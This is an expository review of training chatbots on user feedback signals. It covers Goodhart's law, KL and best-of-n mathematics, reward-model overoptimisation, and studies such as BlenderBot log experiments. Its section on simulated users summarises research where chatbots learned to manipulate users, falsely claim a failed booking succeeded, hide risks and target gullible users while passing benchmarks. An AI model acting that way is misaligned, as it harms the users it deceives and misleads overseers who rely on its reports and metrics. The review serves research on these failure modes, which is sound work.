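Users can also sincerely approve of a response that is bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations for "disempowerment potential", which they divide into three types:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, for instance because the chatbot confirms that someone is persecuting them.
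- **Value judgment distortion:** the user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for instance by sending romantic messages that the chatbot wrote word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, reality distortion, reached that level in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline for all three types.

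Users often approve a response before they know how acting on it will turn out. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them on, and many of these users regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". If a user had given the draft a thumbs-up, the log would still count it as a success after the user regretted sending it.

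Asking users later would help with some of these cases but not all. In another group of about 50, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other false stories that Claude had validated, and many appeared to act on them, for example by ending relationships. Most still believed the stories and expressed no regret. If a company had asked these users a month later whether Claude had helped, many would probably have said yes.

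There are two reasons for caution about the higher thumbs-up rates. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did afterwards, and they note that users may want to defer to the chatbot. Topic could also explain part of the difference, which is the problem of unequal ratios again. Disempowerment potential was concentrated in areas like relationships and lifestyle. If people generally give more thumbs-ups in personal conversations, as they give more hearts at Meta, the rate would be higher even if they didn't prefer disempowering responses.

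The finding still shows that a high thumbs-up rate doesn't prove a response served the user. In ordinary conversations about recipes or spreadsheets, what users approve of and what serves them are probably the same most of the time. They are more likely to differ when the user is upset, wants to be told they are right, or can't check the answer.

### Annotators have biases too

Replacing thumbs-ups with a preference model doesn't remove the problem, because preference models have some of the same faults. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On a set of synthetic prompts, it sometimes preferred the response with more disempowerment potential.

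Annotators may also fail to represent the people who use the product. In CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues discovered from live traffic that their chatbot often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. They also found that their preference model was biased towards English responses to Hindi prompts. A Hindi speaker who got an English answer would have noticed the problem immediately.

In the BlenderBot 3 data, crowdworkers judged 38% of the messages that users had marked "off topic" to be good. The users may well have been right, not careless, because they knew what their questions meant, while the crowdworkers had to guess from the transcript.

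The better argument for annotators is that their biases are easier to correct. After Nie's team found the language problem, they collected extra preference pairs to correct the preference model and added training examples based on the failures. On a difficult test set, the chatbot went from answering in the wrong language 75% of the time to 1.5%. A company can commission comparisons from annotators on exactly the point where its preference model is wrong, but it can't ask users to start putting hearts on valid refusals.

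### Attempts to correct the labels

Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to remove examples that trained P[Love] to penalise valid refusals, but saw only marginal improvement. They went back to largely unfiltered data and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. The safety reward may keep the chatbot safe, but P[Love] itself still penalises refusals.

Removing unreliable users' feedback has helped a little. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, leaving out messages that users had ignored. They then removed feedback from users whose reactions often disagreed with the predictions of a model trained on other data. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on messages where three annotators agreed.

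| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| User reactions | 80.7% |
| User reactions, with unreliable users removed | 82.0% |
| Crowdworker labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworker labels and cleaned user reactions | 89.2% |

The crowdworker set looks far more efficient because it had only 22,928 labels, about a quarter as many as the users provided. However, the test measures agreement with annotators, which favours a classifier trained on their labels. Removing users who disagree with the majority may also discard sincere feedback from people with unusual tastes.

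A more ambitious approach is to use what the user wrote, since "Make it vegan" contains much more information than a thumbs-down. Liu and colleagues took chat-log responses that had drawn complaints and had a stronger language model write two new versions, one from scratch and one with the complaint in view. On the LMSYS data, a reward model scored the version written with the complaint higher only 19% of the time when it was given just the original request, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint.

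Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the judges are at fault. They inserted errors into good responses, so they knew what needed fixing, and had a language model revise each response with and without feedback about the error. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, a strong language model acting as judge should always have preferred that revision. The judge did so 81% of the time when a small model had written the revisions, but only 55% when a larger model had.

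The judge did even worse with real complaints, at 54% for the small model and 34% for the larger one. These figures are less certain because people often disagreed with the automatic check of whether a revision had solved the problem. Still, the experiment with inserted errors shows that a judge can fail to recognise a real improvement, so we shouldn't assume that the user is wrong when a user signal and a language-model judge disagree.

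Many complaints are also personal. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has a good reason to want a different answer, but the next person may want bacon. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% were classified that way. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of the classifications. The other complaints could help personalise a chatbot, but training every user's chatbot on them would be a mistake.

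Unequal ratios have a more obvious remedy, which is to resample the data so that every task has the same share of positive labels. A classifier would then gain nothing from recognising the task, and in the example with tasks A and B, one that knew only the task would have an AUROC of 0.5. Nie and colleagues don't mention trying this in their discussion of the four biases. Resampling would probably not help with ending bias, since users would still give thumbs-ups to goodbyes within each task.

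A chatbot can also pick up habits from the conversations it trains on, so correcting the score may not be enough. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in its prompts, so the team began to clean the prompts too.

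## Why a correlated score can fail once it is optimised

The correlation between predicted thumbs-ups and quality is measured on responses that a chatbot already writes, but training changes which responses it writes. For example, if almost no current responses contain five compliments in a row, the correlation can be excellent even if the score overrates such responses, and a chatbot trained to raise the score may soon start writing them.

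Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a score a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some starting policy. They define reward hacking as a case where a policy that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy did. In one of their test cases, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers. When everyone drives normally, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

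### Three ways to lose the correlation

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it, three of which apply directly to user signals.

The simplest is selection on noise. Every score is partly error, so the responses with the highest scores tend to be luckier than average as well as better than average. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and we measure everything from its average, then:

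expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If a score is quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that such noise can't explain a decline in quality, because expected quality keeps rising with the score. However, this depends on how the noise is distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the score and quality can correlate negatively among the top scores if the noise has a heavier tail than quality does, so that huge errors are more common than hugely good responses.

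Training can also lead the chatbot to produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose a reward model was trained only on short and medium answers, and the medium ones were better. It may learn that longer is better and apply that rule to an answer that fills ten screens. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this kind of failure to extrapolation and ordinary noise to interpolation, and notes that a sharp change outside the familiar range is harder to anticipate.

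A feature of a response can correlate with positive feedback without making the response better. For example, users tend to give thumbs-ups to farewells, so a chatbot may raise its predicted score by saying "good night" sooner, even if it hasn't solved the user's problem.

Fresh labels from the new chatbot's users can correct some of these errors. Users will presumably not give a thumbs-up when the chatbot says "good night" halfway through a visa application, and a classifier retrained on their feedback can learn from that. But if users sincerely reward something that does them no good, such as flattery, the retrained classifier will still score it highly.

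### A worked model

A small model shows how these mechanisms combine. Take one prompt and all the responses that the current chatbot might write to it. Each response has a quality Q and an amount B of some feature that the signal model rewards, such as warm parting words. The ending bias and the other biases that Nie and colleagues found are all candidates for B. Q and B are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The signal score S and the true value V are:

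S = Q + B

V = Q − B²/4

A moderate amount of the feature does little harm. The loss is a quarter of a point at B = 1 but 4 points at B = 4. Negative values of B also cause a loss, since a character that never says goodbye seems curt.

The correlation between S and V follows from three quantities:

- **Covariance:** Var(Q) − E[B³]/4 = 1 − 0 = 1, where E means the average. Positive and negative values of B³ cancel.
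- **Variance of S:** 1 + 1 = 2.
- **Variance of V:** 1 + Var(B²)/16 = 1 + 2/16 = 1.125.

The correlation is therefore 1/√(2 × 1.125), or about 0.67. This is well above the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reached when they predicted satisfaction from search behaviour, so a team could reasonably consider it a good result.

Now the team trains on S with the usual KL penalty. It looks for the policy that maximises:

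average S − β × KL(policy, reference)

The solution multiplies the probability of each response by exp(S/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this policy π* and the rescaling constant Z, so that π* = reference × exp(S/β) / Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into:

β × ln Z − β × KL(policy, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is π* itself. Write t for 1/β, which measures how hard the team optimises. Because exp(tS) = exp(tQ) × exp(tB), we can treat Q and B separately. The density of Q was proportional to exp(−Q²/2), and now it is proportional to:

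exp(−Q²/2 + tQ) = exp(−(Q − t)²/2) × a constant

This is a normal distribution with the same width and a mean of t, so training has shifted Q by t and, by the same reasoning, B by t.

The KL divergence for each shift is the average, under the new distribution, of the log of the ratio of the new density to the old. That log is tQ − t²/2, and since Q now averages t, the divergence is t² − t²/2 = t²/2. The total for the two shifts is t².

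Before training, V averaged −1/4, because B² averaged 1. Afterwards B² averages t² + 1, so V averages t − (t² + 1)/4. The difference is:

gain in V = t − t²/4

| t | KL from the reference (nats) | Gain in the score S | Gain in the true value V | Correlation of S and V among the new responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 0.75 | −0.19 |
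| 4 | 16 | 8 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | −1.25 | −0.39 |

The score S rises steadily throughout. The true value peaks at 4 nats, returns to its starting level at 16, and stays below that level afterwards. A team that watched only S would see it still rising at 20 nats and could not tell that the true value had fallen below its starting level.

The correlation reaches zero exactly where V peaks, and this is no accident. For any score and any value, when training reweights responses by exp(tS), the rate at which average V changes with t is:

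average of (V × S) − (average of V) × (average of S)

This is the covariance of S and V under the policy at that moment. In the worked model it equals 1 − t/2. A correlation study on the current chatbot therefore measures how much the first small step will help. To find out how much the next step will help, the team has to have people judge responses from the new policy and measure the covariance again.

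### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Selecting the best of a few responses is a much smaller step than most reinforcement learning runs. To measure it, rank all possible responses to a prompt by score and give each a percentile U between 0 and 1. A random response is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The winner among n responses has a percentile below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average log of that density:

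KL = ln n + (n − 1) × average of ln U = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the mean of ln U for the winner, which is −1/n. For best-of-4, the result is ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a chatbot has just two possible answers and gives each half the time, picking the best of even a million samples shifts its distribution of answers by at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to come up twice, as in most open-ended chat.

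The highest of four standard normal draws averages 1.03, so best-of-4 in the worked model raises S by 1.03 × √2, or 1.46. Half of that, 0.73, comes from Q. The increase in B² lowers V by only 0.07, so V rises by 0.66. Reaching 4 nats with a single round of selection would take about 150 candidates, and reaching 16 would take about 24 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that is useful here because it requires no knowledge of B. If the score and the true value have correlation r under the reference policy, then:

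(gain in V) / sd(V) ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in S) / sd(S) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here sd is the standard deviation under the reference, and χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of distance between policies. To calculate χ², each response's new probability is divided by its old one, the ratios are averaged under the new policy, and 1 is subtracted from the average. For best-of-4, χ² is 9/7. With r = 0.67, the bound guarantees a gain in V of at least 0.29, whatever form the bias takes. When scores are normally distributed, best-of-4 guarantees some gain if r is above about 0.42.

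For the policy trained with a KL penalty, the same guarantee holds only up to about 0.54 nats. In the worked model, the true value keeps rising well beyond that point, but the team couldn't know this from the correlation alone. Here r is the correlation among responses to the same prompt, which neither Meta team has published for its user signal models.

### Why small steps add up

Suppose a team trains its chatbot to reproduce the best-of-4 winners perfectly, then takes the best of 4 again. Each new candidate matches the best of four original responses, so the new winner matches the best of 16. In general, k rounds are equivalent to best-of-4ᵏ. Five rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024, which has a KL divergence of at most 5.9 nats from the original chatbot. In the worked model, V peaks after four rounds and falls below its starting value after fourteen.

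In real training, the model copies the selected responses imperfectly and also learns from other data, which slows the effect of selection. But Nie and colleagues rebuild their selected dataset with every model update, so the effect can build up across versions.

Repeated reinforcement learning can compound faster than repeated best-of-4. If five training runs each have t = 0.8 and use the previous result as their reference, each run ends 0.64 nats from its reference, about the same as best-of-4, and the five distances add up to 3.2 nats. But the shifts add up to t = 4, which is 16 nats from the original chatbot, where the whole gain has disappeared. Repeated best-of-4 moves less because each round also narrows the range of scores, leaving less variation for the next round to select from.

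For this reason, a KL penalty with a moving reference offers limited protection, and comparing only a few candidates at each step, such as the four Han and colleagues used, does not guarantee mild optimisation.

Retraining the reward model between rounds helps. Gao and colleagues estimate that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, assuming that the square roots of the KL distances from each round add up and that each new reward model is as robust as the last. However, their calculation covers only mismatches between the reward model and its labels. It leaves out mismatches between the labels and what people want, which cause many of the problems with thumbs-ups.

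### The curves that researchers have measured

To find out whether real language models behave like this, Gao and colleagues needed a true value that they could measure cheaply. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as fitted constants, the gains in gold score followed two curves:

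Best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

Both curves rise, peak and fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula based on results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

The worked model gives d × (1 − d/4), which is the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 1/4. The match is partly built in, because a penalty that grows with the square of B always produces such a curve, but it still suggests how to interpret the constants. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss in a mostly to noise, and the decline governed by b mostly to movement outside the training data. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation.

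Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same scores, so the gentler bend in its curve does not mean that it is safer. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score rather than KL. A KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score available at a given KL distance, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

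*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve earlier work reported for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4 to judge the outputs.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains how the peak depends on the amount of data, which Gao's team had not managed to describe cleanly. In its theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds roughly log M, only more data increases the gain, and it does so slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40%.

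The experiments tested how peak gains depend on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted just as well. The experiments used no human labels and only reweighted or selected existing responses, without training a chatbot.

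Companies have a great many user signals, but the quantity doesn't make them safe to optimise. The theory assumes that labels differ from the true reward only by random noise. A million extra thumbs-ups will reduce random error in the classifier, but they won't correct for users' tendency to give a thumbs-up to farewells.

### A difference of degree

Preference models are also imperfect proxies, so this argument applies to them as well as to user signals. Nie and colleagues were training against preference models when version 12 failed.

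Scores can differ in how much weight they give to the wrong features. Suppose a preference model in the worked example has the score Q + B/2. Optimising it shifts Q by t and B by only t/2. The KL divergence is then t²/2 + t²/8, and the gain in V is t − t²/16. Halving the weight on the bias B therefore raises the peak gain from 1 to 4, and the KL divergence at which it occurs from 4 nats to 40. To justify treating user signals differently from its preference model, a team would need to show that the signals give more weight to the wrong features. Nie's team gives plausible reasons to think they do, but no measurements.

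The KL figures also don't show whether a change is harmful, because they measure only distance. In the worked model, raising either Q or B alone by 4 takes 8 nats, but raising Q improves V by 4 while raising B worsens it by 4.

A serious change in behaviour can produce only a small KL divergence. If training raises the probability of one dangerous response from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. The χ² divergence is about 100, because it penalises large increases in probability much more heavily, and Laidlaw and colleagues recommend it as a penalty for that reason. In their language-model experiment, which used a large reward model to measure true reward, the starting policy scored 16.37 and training without any penalty lowered that to 9.16. With the best setting of each penalty, the score was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ², so the choice of penalty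 mattered much less than having one.

### When a second score helps

A team can also combine scores that make different mistakes. Suppose one score is Q + B₁ and another is Q + B₂, where B₁ and B₂ are independent features that both do harm in excess:

V = Q − B₁²/4 − B₂²/4

Optimising the first score alone gives the same curve as before. Optimising the average of the two scores moves Q by t but each feature by only t/2. The KL divergence is then t²/2 + t²/8 + t²/8 = 3t²/4, and the gain in V is t − t²/8. The table compares this case with two others, in which both scores respond to the single feature B of the original model.

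| Score that the team optimises | Highest gain in V | KL at the peak (nats) | KL at which the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Average of two, with independent biases | 2 | 12 | 48 |
| Average of two, with the same bias | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Average of two, with opposite biases | No limit | No peak | Never |

The last row is an ideal case, since Q + B and Q − B average to exactly Q. The errors in p(thumb up) and p(continue) may partly cancel in the same way, since farewells and clarifying questions move the two signals in opposite directions. Nie's team kept these two signals, but they cite consistent and reliable performance as the reason and don't report whether the errors cancel.

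The signals probably share other errors. Flattery could make a user more likely to tap thumbs-up and to write back, and it could also raise an annotator's rating. Averaging three scores that all reward flattery gives no protection against it. The same problem affects experiments that use a gold model in place of people. Gao and colleagues caution that reward models correlate substantially with each other, so their experimental results may not carry over to real preferences. If the gold model shares a flaw with the proxy, the gold model's score won't fall when training exploits that flaw.

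The high correlation between Meta's user signal models and its preference model doesn't show whether combining them would help. In the worked model, two scores with independent biases correlate at 0.5. Two scores with identical biases correlate at 1, but so do two scores with no bias. A team could learn more by taking the responses on which its scores disagree and asking people which score was right.

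## Experiments with logged conversations and simulated users

A company can learn a good deal about what a user signal rewards before releasing anything. It can use the signal to choose among possible responses to old conversations, then ask people to judge the choices. It can also train a chatbot on the reactions of simulated users, which are language models prompted to behave like people.

### Choosing responses from BlenderBot's logs

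The closest early test of a signal like p(continue) is *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, by Pang, Roller and colleagues. They labelled 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot had sent to the public by what the user did next. The simplest label, "replied", records whether the user wrote again. Other labels record whether the user's next message had at least 5 or 20 words, or whether an automatic classifier found it positive or joyful.

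For each label, the researchers trained a classifier to predict it from the conversation and the chatbot's response. They then generated 20 candidate responses to each prompt with a BlenderBot model and selected the one the classifier scored highest. Five crowdworkers compared each selected response with the model's ordinary response, and the researchers took the majority vote. They also used GPT-3.5 to label the behaviour shown in the responses, and its labels matched their own more than 90% of the time.

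| Signal used to pick the response | Wins minus losses (percentage points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary response) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply of 5+ words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| Reply of 20+ words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Reply of 5+ words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
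| Reply of 5+ words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Reply of 5+ words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting for a reply produced more controversial and unfriendly responses, and crowdworkers liked them no better than ordinary responses. Pang and colleagues suggest that the selected responses provoke users into writing again. Selecting for positive or joyful replies roughly halved the share of controversial responses.

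This harm arose from selection alone, without any reinforcement learning. By the best-of-n formula, picking from 20 candidates moves the policy by at most about 2 nats. The average predicted chance of a reply rose only from 95.7% to 99.9%, because the classifier already predicted a high chance of a reply to almost everything. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so even tiny differences in score can change which response is selected.

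The samples are small, however. Selecting for a reply raised the number of controversial responses from 34 to 49 out of 200. If we treat the two sets as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.4 percentage points to a rise of 15.4. The reduction from selecting for joy is better established, with an interval of 2 to 15 points. Of the six signals the researchers tested, only those for joy and for 20-word replies beat the ordinary responses at the 5% significance level. They judged "replied" and the plain 5-word signal on just 100 comparisons each.

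The overall win rate also didn't show the problem, because a chatbot can improve on average while a minority of its responses get worse. Selecting for 20-word replies gave the best result with crowdworkers, who were told that a good response is sensible, engaging and friendly, but it also tied for the most unfriendly responses.

The positive signals had their own bias, towards questions. With the "not negative" signal, 60% of responses asked for information, and the share that asked for something off-topic rose from 3% to 8%. A user may well answer an irrelevant question politely, and a polite answer counts as "not negative".

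Pang and colleagues found that the joy signal's lead grew from 9.5 to 16.8 points when they excluded new responses that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere. They didn't filter the ordinary model's responses in the same way, so the lead was likely to grow anyway. Still, the result is some reason to combine a user signal with a filter.

Because crowdworkers judged single responses, the experiment can't show what happens over a whole conversation. A provocative remark might prompt one more message and then drive the user away. The researchers tried to predict how much longer each conversation would last, but their classifiers were less than 60% accurate on balanced data, so they dropped the idea.

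### Simulated users who reward harmful responses

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of repeatedly training a chatbot on user approval. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, whose reactions became thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels. The researchers then trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad and so doesn't need pairs of responses to compare.

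The experiment covered four settings. In each, the simulated users sometimes rewarded a response that was bad for them.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful plan or habit | To encourage it |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
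| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks, so more users took the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew stronger with training. The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Preliminary experiments gave similar results with a variant of expert iteration, a method close to repeated rejection sampling that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its highest-rated responses. Avoiding KTO would therefore not have solved the problem. A better user signal model would not have solved it either, because the chatbot learned directly from the users' labels, which rewarded the harm.

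In the therapy setting, the researchers also tried a population in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart because each conversation came with some background on the user's character. It still treated them differently in a version that did not tell it the 2% were gullible.

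This kind of targeting is hard to detect from averages. If training produces a KL divergence from the original model of 10 nats in 2% of conversations and zero in the rest, the average is only 0.2 nats. The harmful models also often scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and in the 2% case there was no difference.

A chatbot can target annotators less easily than users, because it normally knows nothing about the person who will judge its response. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. This difference is a stronger argument for preference models than the noise in user labels, which more data can reduce.

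As one of two main remedies, the researchers mixed in publicly available safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training examples. This improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The team tried four versions, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and learned to discourage users from booking instead, which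 is harder for a filter to recognise.

The risk in a real product depends on whether real users reward such responses. Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that determined what the simulated users approved of, and they concede that the risky-choice setting is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of susceptible users is enough to produce the behavior. Their experiment supports this, but it can't establish how large that minority is or whether real users reveal their susceptibility as clearly as simulated ones do.

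Sharma and colleagues found higher thumbs-up rates in real conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This makes the premise more plausible, but it doesn't prove that training on those thumbs-ups would produce targeted manipulation.

Williams and colleagues also noticed that their trained chatbots wrote reasoning that justified the harmful responses, often by appealing to the user's well-being. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found in other settings that such motivated reasoning grew steadily during reinforcement learning. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou studied the related problem of models that compete for audiences. They cite work in which KL regularisation, the usual precaution, reduced misalignment from fine-tuning but also lowered performance.

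### Training on what users write

Several teams have trained chatbots on users' follow-up messages instead of clicks.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest success. Paid crowdworkers described abstract shapes to a model, which had to pick them out of a set of ten. After each round of games, the model reread the conversations and used each worker's later messages to judge which of its moves had been well received. The researchers then retrained it on those moves.

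Over six rounds, the share of games that ended with exactly the right shapes selected rose from 31% to 82%. In the last round, the researchers brought back the original model to check whether workers had just become better at giving instructions. It succeeded in 33% of games, which rules out that explanation. Success was also measured independently of the feedback used for training, so the gain can't be an artefact of that signal.

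Versions that also learned from negative feedback did worse. Chen and colleagues reason that a complaint rules out one move without identifying a better one. But those versions also used different training algorithms, one of which began to produce invalid moves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative feedback.

Feedback was unusually likely to work in the game because workers knew the right answer, could see immediately what the model had selected, and had no reason to approve of a wrong move. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom usually doesn't know the right answer.

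Results from ordinary chat logs are more mixed. Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One method made responses that users had praised more likely and those they had complained about less likely. The others used new responses that GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote either with or without seeing the complaint. The table shows how models trained on WildChat conversations scored on two benchmarks, MT-Bench and the harder WildBench. GPT-4 judged both, and higher scores are better.

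| Training | Vicuna: MT-Bench | Vicuna: WildBench | Mistral: MT-Bench | Mistral: WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as good and bad labels | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New responses to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New responses to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same prompts, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

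Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since new responses to random prompts produced most of that gain without any user feedback. Adding the text of the complaint raised both models' scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench, by almost 20 points for Mistral. Adding it also lowered both models' WildBench scores when the conversations came from LMSYS.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model trained to infer unstated requirements follows them less closely. In the vegan pasta case, the training example would pair a request that doesn't mention veganism with a vegan recipe. A model trained on many such examples will start to guess at unstated requirements.

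Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, reported larger gains. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite its responses based on the user's complaint, then trained it to prefer each rewrite to the original. They also gave the model a summary of the user's tastes drawn from earlier conversations. OpenAI's o3 model judged the results against ChatGPT's original responses to the same users.

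The trained model won 52.0% of these comparisons, up from 32.5% before training. But a control model, trained on new responses generated without the complaint or the original response, won 46.3%. About 14 of the 19.5 points came from training on new responses, and the users' complaints accounted for at most the remaining 6. The researchers also asked ten people to judge 50 responses each, and they preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. The judges did not compare the trained model with the control, so their preference is not evidence that the complaints helped.

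The gains also depended on a reward model, which discarded rewrites it scored below the original and helped to select high-quality examples. Jin and colleagues report that without this filtering, the gains were only 2.5 points in the user-based evaluation and 3.3 on standard benchmarks, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 with it. The filtering protects the chatbot from users' bad suggestions, but it can also discard good ones that the reward model scores too low.

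The same team tested feedback on mathematical reasoning with simulated users, whose comments came from human annotations of which steps were wrong. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, which shows that pointing out errors can help when the errors are identified correctly.

### Methods that use the message directly

Rewriting a whole response can change parts that the user liked. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this by asking how the follow-up changes the model's view of its original response, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). They run the model twice, with and without the follow-up in its prompt, and calculate:

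advantage of a token = ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia in one word, gets "The capital is Canberra" and complains. If the complaint lowers the model's probability of starting with "The" from 40% to 10%, that token has an advantage of ln(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes it less likely. The probability of "Canberra" can stay the same or rise. If the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities with and without that message are nearly equal, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

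The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a collection chosen for its feedback, and on the same number chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
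| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were modest, and training on random conversations slightly reduced performance in maths and coding. But the method needed no reward model or stronger teacher model. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged responses, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so imitating those responses can't explain the improvement.

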